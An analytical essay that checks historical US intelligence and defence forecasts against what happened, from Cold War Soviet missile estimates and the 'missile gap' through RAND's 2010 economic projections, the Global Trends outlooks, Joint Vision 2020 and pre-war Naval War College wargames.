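The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory, in August 1957. It launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Before these events, American estimators expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Afterwards they expected them in 1958 or 1959 and projected a large force soon after that. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the estimates by former CIA estimator Raymond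 Garthoff, gives most of the projections and actual figures below.

| Estimate made | Date it refers to | Soviet ICBMs projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | up to 700 | at most 209 |
| June 1961 | mid-1964 | up to 400 | 209 |
| 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| 1966 | mid-1971 | 800–1,100 | about 1,450 |
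| 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The projections from 1957 to mid-1961 implied that the Soviet Union would soon be well ahead, a lead that became known as the "missile gap". Senator John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 presidential campaign. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the numbers now known show that he consistently misdescribed the trend. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of its clumsy first ICBM and was waiting for a better one.

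Smith recalled that the estimators had virtually no hard information beyond the successful test of 1957, so they relied on what American missile experts thought a country could manufacture after such a test. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) calls this mirror-imaging, because predictions that the Soviet Union would produce 500 missiles a year rested on American industrial capacity. The estimators had made a similar mistake about bombers a few years earlier. They projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet air force never had more than 150, plus about 50 converted to tankers.

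The agencies also read the same evidence differently. The Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence took the pause to mean that the missile worked and was already going into service, while the CIA, Army and Navy correctly thought its designers had run into problems. The Army and Navy consistently gave the lowest and most accurate figures. The Air Force gave the highest, and in June 1961 it still thought there might be 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966. The Soviet Union reached that number in 1971. If the Air Force's figure is read as a forecast of pace, growth that was forecast to take five years took ten, a pace ratio of 0.5.

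The estimators overestimated the number of Soviet missiles that could reach America but underestimated the number that could reach only Europe and Asia. In February 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to deploy 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles by mid-1961 and then stop, but the total reached 709. They had also expected the medium bomber force to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. Garthoff sees mirror-imaging here too. American planners cared most about intercontinental war and regarded Europe as "peripheral", but Soviet planners saw the American bombers and missiles based near their borders as an urgent threat.

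### The projections of the 1960s

With satellites, American counts of existing launchers became accurate, as did projections for the next year or two, but not projections for five to ten years ahead. The actual number was above the top of every long-range projection in the table from the 1964 to 1966 estimates. Even the Air Force, whose dissenting estimate in 1964 was higher, projected only 600 to 900 launchers for 1970.

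Smith accepted in 1969 that the criticism of these figures was fair, though he thought a few defences were possible. One might be that the final totals depend on which launchers are counted. Soviet records that leave out older missile types give 1,416 ICBMs for 1976 instead of 1,601, but that is still above 1,200, the top of the 1966 range.

By then the estimators had plenty of photographs, but they misjudged what the Soviet leaders wanted. They assumed that Moscow wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", which a few hundred well-protected missiles would provide, and in 1964 they wrote, without dissent from any agency, that it would not try to match the total American force. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also said it wanted a deterrent and was deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs. Mirror-imaging had done much to create the missile gap, but here it would have made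 the estimate more accurate. If the estimators had assumed that the Soviet Union would simply copy the American total of 1,054, their figure for 1970 would have been about 320 too low, whereas the top of their 1964 range was about 670 too low.

Robert Hewitt and two colleagues gave a similar explanation when they reviewed the decade's estimates for the CIA in 1976. The estimators had overrated Soviet worries about provoking an American response and underrated the pressure from the Soviet military and other institutions to keep building. The estimators also doubted that going much beyond equality would have real military value, and assumed that the Soviet leaders would agree.

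Hewitt and his colleagues also found a large overestimate. The estimators had expected the Soviet Union to defend many targets with anti-ballistic missiles, or ABMs, which shoot down incoming warheads. Estimates in the late 1960s gave as many as 7,000 launchers as a possibility. The Soviet Union built defences only around Moscow, and by 1974 a treaty limited it to 100 launchers. The ICBM projections of the 1960s were therefore too low, but this was not true of the decade's estimates as a whole.

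### Missile accuracy and the "window of vulnerability"

In the 1970s the two countries began to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile. Officials in Washington now worried mainly about whether Soviet warheads were accurate enough to destroy America's Minuteman missiles in their underground silos. Analysts measure accuracy by the *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target inside which half the warheads will land.

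Small differences in this radius matter a great deal. If warheads scatter symmetrically around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one lands within a distance R is

1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Suppose a warhead destroys a silo only if it lands within 300 metres. With a CEP of 250 metres, one warhead has a 63 per cent chance of destroying the silo and two have an 86 per cent chance. With a CEP of 400 metres, the chances are 32 and 54 per cent. If the attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 such silos and all the warheads arrive, about 136 silos survive with the smaller CEP and about 458 with the larger.

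*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compared the American figures with Soviet test data from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee secretary for the defence industry.

| Soviet missiles | US estimate of CEP | Soviet data |
|---|---|---|
| First multiple-warhead missiles, mid-1970s | 470 m, revised after 1976 to about 400 m | 650–700 m |
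| Improved versions, from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The Soviets tested the improved versions over about 6,300 kilometres, but in a war the missiles would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres, so they would probably have been even less accurate.

American estimates implied that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy nearly all the Minuteman force in a surprise attack. Intelligence data from 1978 suggested that by 1988 no more than about 17 of the 1,000 silos would survive an attack with two warheads per silo. Politicians and defence experts began to speak of a "window of vulnerability" that would last from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

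The window also depended on the doubtful assumption that an American president would not dare to retaliate, because the Soviet Union could then attack American cities. A Soviet first strike would have left the American bombers and submarines intact, and a 1980 estimate held that these alone could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's economic value.

In *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces* (1989), the CIA found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overstated how fast the Soviet Union would replace its old missiles and bombers, even in projections that assumed a low level of Soviet effort. In 1975 US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to replace over 90 per cent of them within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 per cent. Of 17 weapon systems whose arrival the agencies had predicted since 1970, ten came later than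 forecast, six came on time and one came early.

### Underestimation or exaggeration?

People who thought that American intelligence constantly underestimated the Soviet Union could point to its estimates of Soviet ICBMs in the 1960s. Senator Thomas Dodd told the Senate in 1969 that the agencies had "erred far more frequently on the conservative side than otherwise". The strategist Albert Wohlstetter became the best-known advocate of this view. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let a group of outside experts, Team B, write a rival estimate from the same secret data. Team B wrote in its introduction, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), that its task was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimators thought. Even if its members were as objective as they said they tried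 to be, looking for the case on one side is a poor way to find the most likely answer.

One of Eisenhower's former White House advisers argued the opposite in The New York Review of Books while the United States and the Soviet Union were concluding the SALT II arms treaty. American intelligence agencies gave a median case and a worst case for Soviet forces, and the adviser argued that the actual forces had very rarely exceeded the worst case. According to the adviser, alarmists in Washington treated the worst case as the likely one and then demanded weapons to meet it. The adviser conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated the ICBM build-up of the late 1960s.

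The choice of years can make the estimates look too low or too high. The ICBM projections from 1964 to 1966 were all too low, but the estimates from 1955, beginning with bombers, to mid-1961 include very large exaggerations of the number of weapons that could reach America. The choice of weapon can also change the conclusion, as the estimates for medium-range missiles in 1960 and ABMs in the late 1960s show.

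An estimate can look too low or too high depending on whether its median or its worst case is used. In 1969 the agencies projected at least 1,300 Soviet ICBMs in the longer term. The CIA declined to give a maximum, but the military services put it at 1,800. The Soviet force levelled off at about 1,600 under the arms agreement of 1972, so the minimum was about 300 too low, the services' maximum about 200 too high, and the midpoint of 1,550 about 50 too low. Most of the published figures for the missile gap are maximums ("up to 500"), which make the exaggeration look somewhat larger than a median would, though the error was very large either way. The choice does not matter for the estimates of 1964 to 1966, which were too low even at their maximum.

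Smith tried to answer Dodd by listing weapons with the dates when estimators had expected them, and concluded that wrong dates were usually too early. His list is weak support for this. The medium jet bomber and the ABM did arrive later than forecast, but the first surface-to-air missile arrived earlier, and so did the ICBM if one uses the 1954 estimate's most likely date instead of its earliest possible one. Smith himself said of the whole body of estimates that "almost any proposition can be defended by citations from it". The CIA later counted ten weapons that arrived late and one that arrived early, which is much better evidence that the estimators of the 1970s and 1980s expected new weapons too soon.

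### Did one error cause the next?

The estimates were too high, then too low, then too high again, which suggests that the estimators overcorrected. Embarrassment over the missile gap might have made them reluctant to project large forces. After they missed the build-up of the 1960s, they might have become reluctant to project small ones.

Little evidence supports the first half of this story. The estimates of September 1961 and July 1962, written just after the missile gap collapsed, were still somewhat too high. The low projections began in 1963, and the estimators justified them by what they thought the Soviet leaders wanted. If embarrassment had made the estimators wary of large numbers, they probably would not have allowed for thousands of ABM launchers a few years later. Hewitt and his colleagues do not mention the missile gap in their explanation.

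The second half is more convincing. The Wilson Center dates the loss of confidence in estimates of Soviet strategic forces to the mid-1960s and attributes it partly to the unexpected growth of those forces. Garthoff thinks the low projections heightened concern about Soviet aims and eventually led to Team B. The CIA's 1989 review found a more direct connection. Analysts had used the rapid build-up of the late 1960s as a guide to how fast later missiles would enter service, but the Soviet Union never came near that rate again. Extrapolating from that unusual period would have misled analysts even if their earlier low projections had not embarrassed them.

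Missile accuracy is a harder case. Garthoff writes that the agencies tended to underestimate it in the early 1970s and then overestimated it, "perhaps in part in overcompensation". But Podvig's data show that in 1974, before any correction, the Americans already overestimated the accuracy of the first multiple-warhead missiles. The larger error came after October 1977, when the Soviet Union began to test improved versions of these missiles. American analysts apparently mistook the improved versions for the next generation, which they had not expected until the 1980s, and assumed they were as accurate as that generation was predicted to be. Podvig and Garthoff disagree about Team B's part in this. Podvig notes that the official accuracy figures moved towards Team B's view after 1976, while Garthoff attributes the change to the flight tests. Either account could be true even if the analysts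 were not making up for an earlier mistake.

One wrong estimate can also lead to another by changing the adversary's forces. Helene Boatner, who ran the CIA's product evaluation staff, suggested in 1984 that the missile gap scare had led to a large American build-up, which spurred the Soviet Union to speed up and expand its own programmes. If so, the high estimates of the 1950s helped to make those of the 1960s too low, without any change in how the estimators thought. The adviser in The New York Review of Books similarly argues that exaggerated fears of Soviet ABMs were a main justification for putting several warheads on each American missile. This is plausible but hard to prove. Podvig found that Soviet programmes in the 1970s followed mostly from the inertia of the military industry and had little to do with American actions.

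### Counting forces and judging intentions

The agencies were good at counting missiles once they could photograph them. Podvig confirms that American intelligence knew the size and make-up of the Soviet ICBM force well, even when it was badly wrong about the missiles' accuracy. The agencies were worse at counting what satellites could not see, such as military manpower. Soviet manpower rose from under 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53 and fell back to about 4 million by the late 1950s, but American estimates in the early and middle 1950s stayed between 4 and 4.5 million.

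Unlike a count of existing missiles, a projection of the force ten years ahead depends on how many missiles the other government will want and be able to afford. The low ICBM projections of the 1960s were judgments about Soviet intentions, although they were presented as ranges of launchers, much like the counts beside them. A projection can also be right by accident. From 1970 to 1977, the projected ranges for Soviet warheads included the actual number, but by the middle of the decade this was because two errors cancelled out. Analysts expected new missiles to enter service faster than they did, and assumed each submarine missile would carry about half as many warheads as it did.

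The estimators had a mixed record on whether the Soviet Union would start a war. In November 1950 they warned of "grave danger of war" and expected Soviet relative strength to peak around 1952. By 1960 they had concluded that the Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a general war, which seems to have been right. Air Force intelligence dissented, warning of a critical period of 24 months in which Moscow might force the United States to fight or back down. The Cuban missile crisis came within that time, but it arose from Soviet weakness, and Moscow backed down. The other estimators did not foresee the crisis either. In September 1962 they gave the impression that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because this would be out of character and probably disastrous. American spy planes photographed the missiles there a month later.

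American intelligence agencies saw Soviet troops gather before the invasions of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, and around Poland in 1980 and 1981, when no invasion followed. They could not say in any of these cases whether Soviet leaders would send the troops in.

More information about Soviet weapons did not settle the argument about their purpose. Team B took the build-up of the 1970s as evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. The documents Podvig used suggest that the main aim was to have missiles left after an American attack. The Soviet Union spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles and early-warning radars, and did not deploy a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate. The documents are one official's papers, so they can't prove what the whole leadership wanted, and Podvig does not claim that the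 programmes were benign. But the spending is easier to explain if Soviet leaders feared a first strike than if they were planning one.

The estimators were also slow to recognise a change of policy. In December 1988 they wrote that they had detected no changes under Mikhail Gorbachev that clearly showed new ideas about security or new limits on resources. Less than a week later he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. CIA analysts had written in June that there was "a good chance" of unilateral cuts by the end of the decade, but none of the joint estimates had included the possibility of a major unilateral cut in Europe.

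## Official outlooks over ten to twenty-five years

In April 1989, four months after Gorbachev announced his troop cuts, the RAND Corporation published projections of Soviet output and military spending up to 2010. RAND, a research institute with many Pentagon contracts, had prepared them for the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy, which was to propose an American defence strategy for the next two decades. Such outlooks cover a longer period and many more countries than most intelligence estimates. Forecasters preparing them also have to decide whether to assume that an adversary will still exist.

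### RAND's projections to 2010

Wolf, Hildebrandt and colleagues (1989), in *Long-Term Economic and Military Trends, 1950-2010*, projected the gross national product (GNP) of 15 countries. For each one they used a production function, a formula that derives a country's output from its labour, its capital (machines and buildings) and its productivity:

GNP = C × e^(at) × K^b × L^(1−b)

K is capital, L is labour, t is the number of years since 1950 and C is a constant. The rate of productivity growth is a, and b is capital's share of national income. Output grows each year by roughly a, plus b times the growth of capital, plus (1 − b) times the growth of labour. For China after 1995, the team assumed growth of 1 per cent in productivity, 7 per cent in capital and 1.5 per cent in labour, with b at 0.4. Output growth is then 1.0 + 2.8 + 0.9 = 4.7 per cent a year.

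They projected each country's military spending by multiplying its GNP by the share they expected it to spend on its forces. They then added up the part spent on weapons and military buildings and subtracted depreciation to get the country's "military capital stock".

The table compares their figures for the four largest economies with growth rates from the World Bank's *World Development Indicators* (2012). GNP is in trillions of 1986 dollars. Growth is in per cent a year, first for the 1990s and then for the 2000s.

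| Country | GNP 1990 | GNP 2010 | Projected growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.7 | 7.9 | 2.6, 2.6 | 3.6, 1.8 |
| China | 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.7, 4.7 | 10.6, 10.8 |
| Japan | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.0, 2.7 | 1.0, 0.9 |
| Soviet Union | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.6, 1.6 | −4.7, 5.4 (Russia only) |

The dollar totals are in old prices, so only the growth rates and the ratios between countries are worth checking. The projection for the American economy was almost exactly right over the twenty years, because a fast decade and a slow one cancelled out. Wolf and colleagues expected the Chinese economy to grow to 2.5 times its 1990 size, and it grew to about 7.6 times. They expected Japan's to grow by 75 per cent, and it grew by about 21 per cent. China achieved the growth they projected for twenty years in nine, a pace ratio of about 2.2. Japan's pace ratio was about 0.3.

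Their main conclusion, that economic and military power would keep shifting towards the Pacific, was right. They expected the combined output of China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to overtake that of the United States by 2010. It did, by more than they expected, although nearly all the growth came from China and Japan's weak growth lowered the total.

Some of the projected ratios look more accurate than they were. Wolf and colleagues projected that China would draw level with Japan in 2010, using purchasing-power parities, which adjust for differences in prices between countries. By that measure, China had been ahead since 2002, so the projection was eight years late. A reviewer who used market exchange rates would wrongly judge it exactly right, because China overtook Japan at those rates in 2010, according to the Asian Productivity Organization's *APO Productivity Databook 2013* (2013).

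They also put China's output in 1990 at 32 per cent of America's. Working backwards from the Asian Productivity Organization's figure for 2011, using the growth rates above, gives only about 16 per cent. They projected that China would reach 48 per cent of American output by 2010, and the actual figure was about 70. The gap would have been wider if the high starting point had not offset part of the error in growth.

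The growth forecast was low because of the team's assumptions about productivity and investment. The team assumed that Chinese productivity would grow by 1 per cent a year, but it grew by an average of 3.2 per cent a year between 1970 and 2011. Using 3.2 per cent in the formula raises the forecast to 6.9 per cent, so the team must also have greatly underestimated the growth of capital. They knew that the Chinese government expected growth of 6 to 7 per cent for the rest of the century, and that their forecast was well below China's recent record.

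A simple baseline is to assume that each country would keep growing at its 1980s rate. Wolf and colleagues printed those rates too, though they had to estimate the last few years of the decade. For the 13 countries with comparable World Bank figures, a group that excludes the Soviet Union and Taiwan, their projections missed actual annual growth by an average of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the baseline. The production functions usefully made the assumptions explicit, but they did not make the forecasts more accurate than the baseline.

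The military projections are weaker still, because Wolf and colleagues assumed that each country would set its military spending without regard to anyone else's ("reactive effects were not modeled"). They mentioned that Japan and perhaps India might respond to a Chinese build-up, but left this out of the figures. They also assumed that China's military spending would rise from 3.1 per cent of output in 1985 to 6 per cent after 2000, whereas most outside estimates for 2010 were nearer 2 per cent.

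### The Soviet cases

Wolf and colleagues thought the Soviet economy was especially hard to predict, so they added four alternatives to their base case. In A, Gorbachev's reforms (perestroika) succeed and the economy starts from a high level. In B, the reforms fail. In C, they succeed but the economy starts from a low level. D is the same as A except that military spending stays constant. The resulting forecasts of Soviet GNP in 2010 ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 trillion dollars, which they called "extremely wide".

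The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, less than three years after publication, and none of the five cases allowed for this. The case in which perestroika failed still projected that the Soviet economy would grow by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1990, and that the state would spend 402 billion dollars on its forces in 2010, close to the 411 billion in the base case. The cases varied the size of the economy and the military's share of it, but the production function used for the projections had no term for whether the state would survive.

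The base case correctly projected that the Soviet share of world output would shrink. Russia's economy contracted by 4.7 per cent a year in the 1990s and recovered to roughly its 1990 size in the 2000s. But an American planner who expected slow Soviet decline would have prepared for a weaker version of the same opponent. The problems of the 1990s included nuclear weapons in four successor states and wars in several former Soviet republics.

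West Germany, like the Soviet Union, changed radically during the forecast period. Wolf and colleagues projected its output and military spending to 2010, but it absorbed East Germany in October 1990. They also warned that slow growth might threaten stability in Egypt. An uprising did come in January 2011, just after their horizon, but slow growth was not the cause, because Egypt's economy had grown more than twice as fast as they projected over the previous two decades.

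### Twenty claims from *Global Trends*

Forecasters in the late 1990s might have been expected to allow for another shock as large as the recent Soviet collapse. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2010* (1997) was based on conferences with academics, journalists, business people and officials in autumn 1996. The council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000) drew even more heavily on outside experts.

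The table scores ten claims from each outlook. The claims can be checked by an outsider and cover the subjects that critics and defenders of the series argue about most, so they are not a random sample. A claim gets 1 if it was true by the target year, for whatever reason, and ½ if it was partly true. The last column gives the score of a baseline forecast that things would stay as they were when the Council wrote.

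| Year | Claim | What happened | Council | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Saddam Hussein no longer rules Iraq | An American-led invasion removed him in 2003 | 1 | 0 |
| 2010 | North Korea transformed, military tensions in Korea over | North Korea tested nuclear weapons and shelled a South Korean island | 0 | 1 |
| 2010 | Moscow does not easily regain power lost to the regions | Vladimir Putin regained it within a few years | 0 | 0 |
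| 2010 | Russia too weak to project force beyond its close neighbours | It fought Georgia, a neighbour, in 2008 | 1 | 1 |
| 2010 | China not yet East Asia's dominant military power | As forecast | 1 | 1 |
| 2010 | Taiwan's status unresolved, risk of war low | As forecast | 1 | 1 |
| 2010 | A de facto Palestinian state | Limited self-rule under two rival governments | ½ | ½ |
| 2010 | Mexico's ruling party loses its dominance | It lost the presidency in 2000 | 1 | 0 |
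| 2010 | No movement threatens US interests on a global scale | Al-Qaida did | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | East Asian growth continues | Developing East Asia grew by 8.5% a year in the 1990s and 9.4% in the 2000s | 1 | 1 |
| 2015 | World growth returns to the high levels of the 1960s | 2.7% a year in the 2000s, after 2.9% in the 1990s | 0 | 1 |
| 2015 | Emerging Asia, led by China and India, grows fastest | As forecast | 1 | 1 |
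| 2015 | Japan grows faster than in the 1990s | 0.9% a year in the 2000s, after 1.0% | 0 | 1 |
| 2015 | No substantial rise in real energy prices | Fuel prices rose steeply in the 2000s | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | Terrorism moves from state sponsors to transnational networks | As forecast | 1 | 1 |
| 2015 | North Korea, and probably Iran, threaten the US with ICBMs | North Korea first tested one in 2017, and Iran had none | 0 | 1 |
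| 2015 | Russia unable to project significant conventional power | It seized Crimea in 2014 and began bombing in Syria in 2015 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | Most of China's armed forces not fully modernised | As forecast | 1 | 1 |
| 2015 | United States still the dominant military power | As forecast | 1 | 1 |
| 2015 | Military confrontations in East Asia ("better-than-even chance") | Several, including the shelling of 2010 | 1 | 1 |

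The Council scores 11½ out of 20, or 58 per cent, and the baseline 13½, or 68 per cent. A two-mark gap in a hand-picked sample proves little, and another reviewer's marking could easily change it. The Council beats the baseline on Iraq and Mexico but loses to it on North Korea, the world economy, Japan and missile programmes, where it expected changes that did not happen. Both score nothing on four claims, including those about al-Qaida and the recovery of Russian power, which are probably the two most important for American defence.

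Critics most often mention the error about North Korea. Gardner, in *2010 the year in failed predictions*, listed it alongside a Russian analyst's forecast that the United States would break into six pieces by mid-2010. By 2000 the Council had changed its mind. It treated Korean unification as one possibility and discussed what North Korea's weapons would mean if the two Koreas stayed divided. But it did not include Korea in its published list of revised projections.

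The Council correctly forecast that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq, but did not say how his rule would end. A reader who expected a coup or a natural death would have been unprepared for an American occupation. Three years after that forecast, the Council wrote that Iraq might have an ICBM by 2015, and that the Middle East was more likely to see terrorism and insurgency than conventional war. The United States then started a conventional war in Iraq, and an insurgency followed. The outlooks describe at length how other countries might use force, but contain very little about what the United States might do.

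### Terrorism and the financial crisis

The Washington Times (2012) called terrorism the biggest miss of the 2015 outlook, because the Council had mentioned "neither al Qaeda nor the possibility of a terror attack on American soil". The complaint about American soil is unfair, because the Council wrote that asymmetric methods, which avoid an opponent's strengths, would be the main feature of most threats to "the US homeland". It also expected some terrorists to attempt chemical or biological attacks, possibly on the United States itself.

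Still, the most direct forecast about terrorist targets in *Global Trends 2015* was that groups would keep attacking American military and diplomatic facilities abroad, and increasingly American companies and citizens too. Nobody could have inferred from this that an attack would kill nearly 3,000 people in the United States within a year, or that two long wars would follow. The CIA later collected the outlook's passages on terrorism as *"Global Trends 2015" Terrorism-Related Excerpts* in the "War on Terrorism" section of its website. Anyone who read only those excerpts would overrate the outlook, because its other claims deserve less credit.

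The Council failed to recognize the Asian financial crisis while it was happening. When it reissued the 2010 outlook in November 1997, it wrote that the year's events had "buttressed" its judgments. Thailand had devalued its currency that July, and the crisis had already spread to Indonesia. In 2000 the Council admitted that it had not foreseen the crisis. Its forecast of continued growth in East Asia was still right over the whole period, so a forecast can be correct about the end point even if it misses a collapse along the way.

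The 2008 crisis is harder to score. World output fell by 2.1 per cent in 2009, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. In 2000 the Council had put a sustained American downturn first among five things that could hold back growth. It thought such a downturn would begin with foreigners losing confidence in an economy with a large trade deficit and low savings, but the crisis began with bad mortgages and failing banks. The Council gave no probability for the downturn, and its main projection was a long boom. It deserves some credit for naming the danger, but anyone who relied on the main projection would have been badly misled.

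### Accuracy or broader thinking

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock criticised the series in *Foreign Policy* in 2012. In the passage reproduced in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting*, they said that most experts do only marginally better than chance at predicting events five years ahead, and that predicting fifteen to twenty years ahead must be harder. They accepted that the analysts were talented and under pressure, but wanted the Council to attach explicit, testable probabilities to possible futures and run experiments on whether this improved its accuracy. Horowitz told The Washington Times that such outlooks tend to project current conventional wisdom into the distant future. The forecast of a return to 1960s growth, written at the end of the 1990s boom, fits this well, and so does the North Korean forecast if many experts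 in 1996 expected the regime to fall.

The Council's chairman wrote in 2000 that the outlook was meant to make policymakers think "beyond their inboxes". Pavgi's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* quotes David Gordon, one of the outlook's main authors, who described it as "explorations" rather than predictions. He thought it had been right about the most important development, the rise of China, which was not yet widely expected in 2000.

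This defence does not work for the 2010 outlook. The Council wrote there that its "driving principle" was to present the most likely consequences of global trends, and that it had decided against an extensive list of alternative scenarios. It is therefore fair to score those consequences as forecasts. The 2015 outlook has an appendix with four alternative futures, but its main text is mostly a list of things that "will" happen.

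Jon Western, an international relations scholar, raised a different objection in *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (Duck of Minerva, 2012). He doubted that small gains in accuracy would make the United States safer, since policymakers have their own views of the future and may ignore the outlooks. He also feared that precise probabilities would give them false confidence. But the word "will" conveys more confidence than a stated 60 per cent, and most of the Council's failed claims used it. Western's doubt about whether anyone acts on these documents is harder to answer, because neither side offered evidence that an outlook had changed a decision.

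### Leaving out breaks in continuity

The Council explained in 1997 why it had not tried to forecast surprises: "Genuine discontinuities—sharp nonevolutionary breaks with the past—are rare". They are rare in any one year, but an outlook covers many years and many countries. Suppose that five important states each have an independent 2 per cent chance every year of a revolution, collapse or similar break. The chance that at least one has such a break within twenty years is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent, even though continuity is the most likely future for each state.

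This is why an outlook can choose the most likely path for every country and still be misleading as a whole. The reluctance to foresee change that Smith found in 1958 is only part of the problem, since the Council did forecast change in Korea and would have scored better by forecasting none.

CIA's *Limits of Prediction* treats discontinuities as impossible to forecast. That is probably true of their dates, but RAND could have included a Soviet breakup as a case without dating it or calling it likely. Three of its four alternatives assumed that perestroika would succeed. Adding a breakup as a fifth, even at 5 per cent, would have scored barely better than leaving it out, with a squared error of 0.90 instead of 1. But the commission could then have asked who would control Soviet nuclear weapons.

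### *Joint Vision 2020* and the missing opponent

The Pentagon published *Joint Vision 2020* in 2000 to guide how American forces should develop. It is mostly a statement of aims, but the aims rested on a forecast that forces with better information would win quickly in any kind of conflict. *Joint Vision 2020* called the result "full spectrum dominance" and said that the presence of a decisive force, or even the expectation of it, might make an enemy surrender "after minimal resistance".

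Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired Army officer, reviewed it twenty years later in The American Conservative's *Grading the Pentagon’s Joint Vision 2020*. He thought it left out history, politics and culture, and so the reasons people fight. When American forces invaded Iraq in 2003, they took Baghdad within weeks, much as the vision implied, but then spent years fighting insurgents who had far worse technology and adapted at least as fast. In Afghanistan, the Taliban lost power in 2001 and took it back in 2021.

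Bacevich, who opposed these wars, judges the document harshly. He concedes that the armed forces had not yet put its vision into practice when the wars began, so its supporters can say that nobody tested it properly. The document also acknowledges that enemies would use asymmetric methods, and ranks these among the serious dangers the country faced. It does not work through how such an enemy would respond to American superiority, for example by avoiding battle and waiting for the Americans to leave. O'Hanlon had doubted the supposed revolution in military affairs on technical grounds, but much of the technology worked in these wars and they still went badly.

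This criticism does not depend on hindsight, because in 1997 the National Intelligence Council had already written that opponents would avoid conventional battle with the United States and try to weaken public support for using its forces abroad. It warned that a "doctrine of massive technological superiority" might prove as limited as the threat of massive nuclear retaliation had been forty years earlier. In 2000 it added that enemies would try "to exhaust American will". The council's outlooks were wrong about Korea and world growth, but they described America's next opponents far better than the military planners did.

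### What net assessment offices have published

Net assessment is supposed to prevent this kind of mistake. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment practiced it for half a century, but its main assessments were secret and most still are. Outsiders can check only a handful of related documents.

Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015, and Charles Wolf chaired the working group that received RAND's projections. The projections contain more numbers than any other public work connected with the office, but they leave out the interaction between rivals that defines a net assessment. Krepinevich's 1992 assessment of the military-technical revolution came from the office itself, and a think tank published it ten years later. Its general argument about precision weapons and information has held up well, but it gives no dates, so nobody can score its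 timing.

The office also paid outsiders for studies. In 2003 two consultants, Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall, wrote *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario* for it. In the scenario, a storm breaks through Dutch sea defences in 2007 and makes The Hague unliveable, and northern Europe then cools by up to 3°C between 2010 and 2020. Neither happened. Schwartz and Randall had called the scenario plausible but not the most likely one. They gave it no probability, so its failure is almost no evidence about their judgment, and even less about Marshall's.

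Outsiders cannot judge the office's record more systematically because they do not know how many forecasts it made or which developments its secret assessments covered. Former staff and admirers have greatly influenced which papers people remember, and they naturally remember the ones that proved right. Britain set up its own office for net assessment in 2022, so it is too early to check its long-range judgments.

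The office's influence on officials is even harder to trace, because it advised the secretary of defense in private. Its reputation for foresight may be deserved, but no one can check it from the public record. The Pentagon could make that possible without revealing current plans by releasing every assessment from, say, the 1970s and 1980s, including those that proved wrong.

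## Wargames compared with the wars that followed

RAND's projections to 2010 left out how rivals would react to one another, and *Joint Vision 2020* barely considered an enemy who would avoid fighting on American terms. In a wargame, by contrast, someone has to play the enemy, and that person usually wants to win. Americans played several well-known wargames before their wars with Japan, in Vietnam and in Iraq, so those games can be compared with the wars that followed. A more recent set of games is about a Russian attack on the Baltic states, which has not happened.

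### The Naval War College and Japan

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College learned largely through wargames. The naval historian Norman Friedman, writing for the Hoover Institution, says that each year's games ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on War Plan Orange, the Navy's plan for fighting Japan. Students played the game and instructors ran it, using rules that reflected what the Navy then believed about both sides' ships and aircraft.

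Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet for most of the war, told students at the college in 1960 that so many people had played out the war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise". The blog Navy Matters, in *War Games* (2013), quotes him making one exception, for the kamikaze, the Japanese suicide air attacks late in the war. Another essay for the Hoover Institution quotes him without the exception and calls the remark part of a myth that the college secured victory simply by doing its job well.

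Nimitz was exaggerating, even allowing for the exception he made. He got his command because the attack on Pearl Harbor had surprised his predecessor. The war ended after the United States dropped two atomic bombs, which no player in the 1920s or 1930s could have included in a game.

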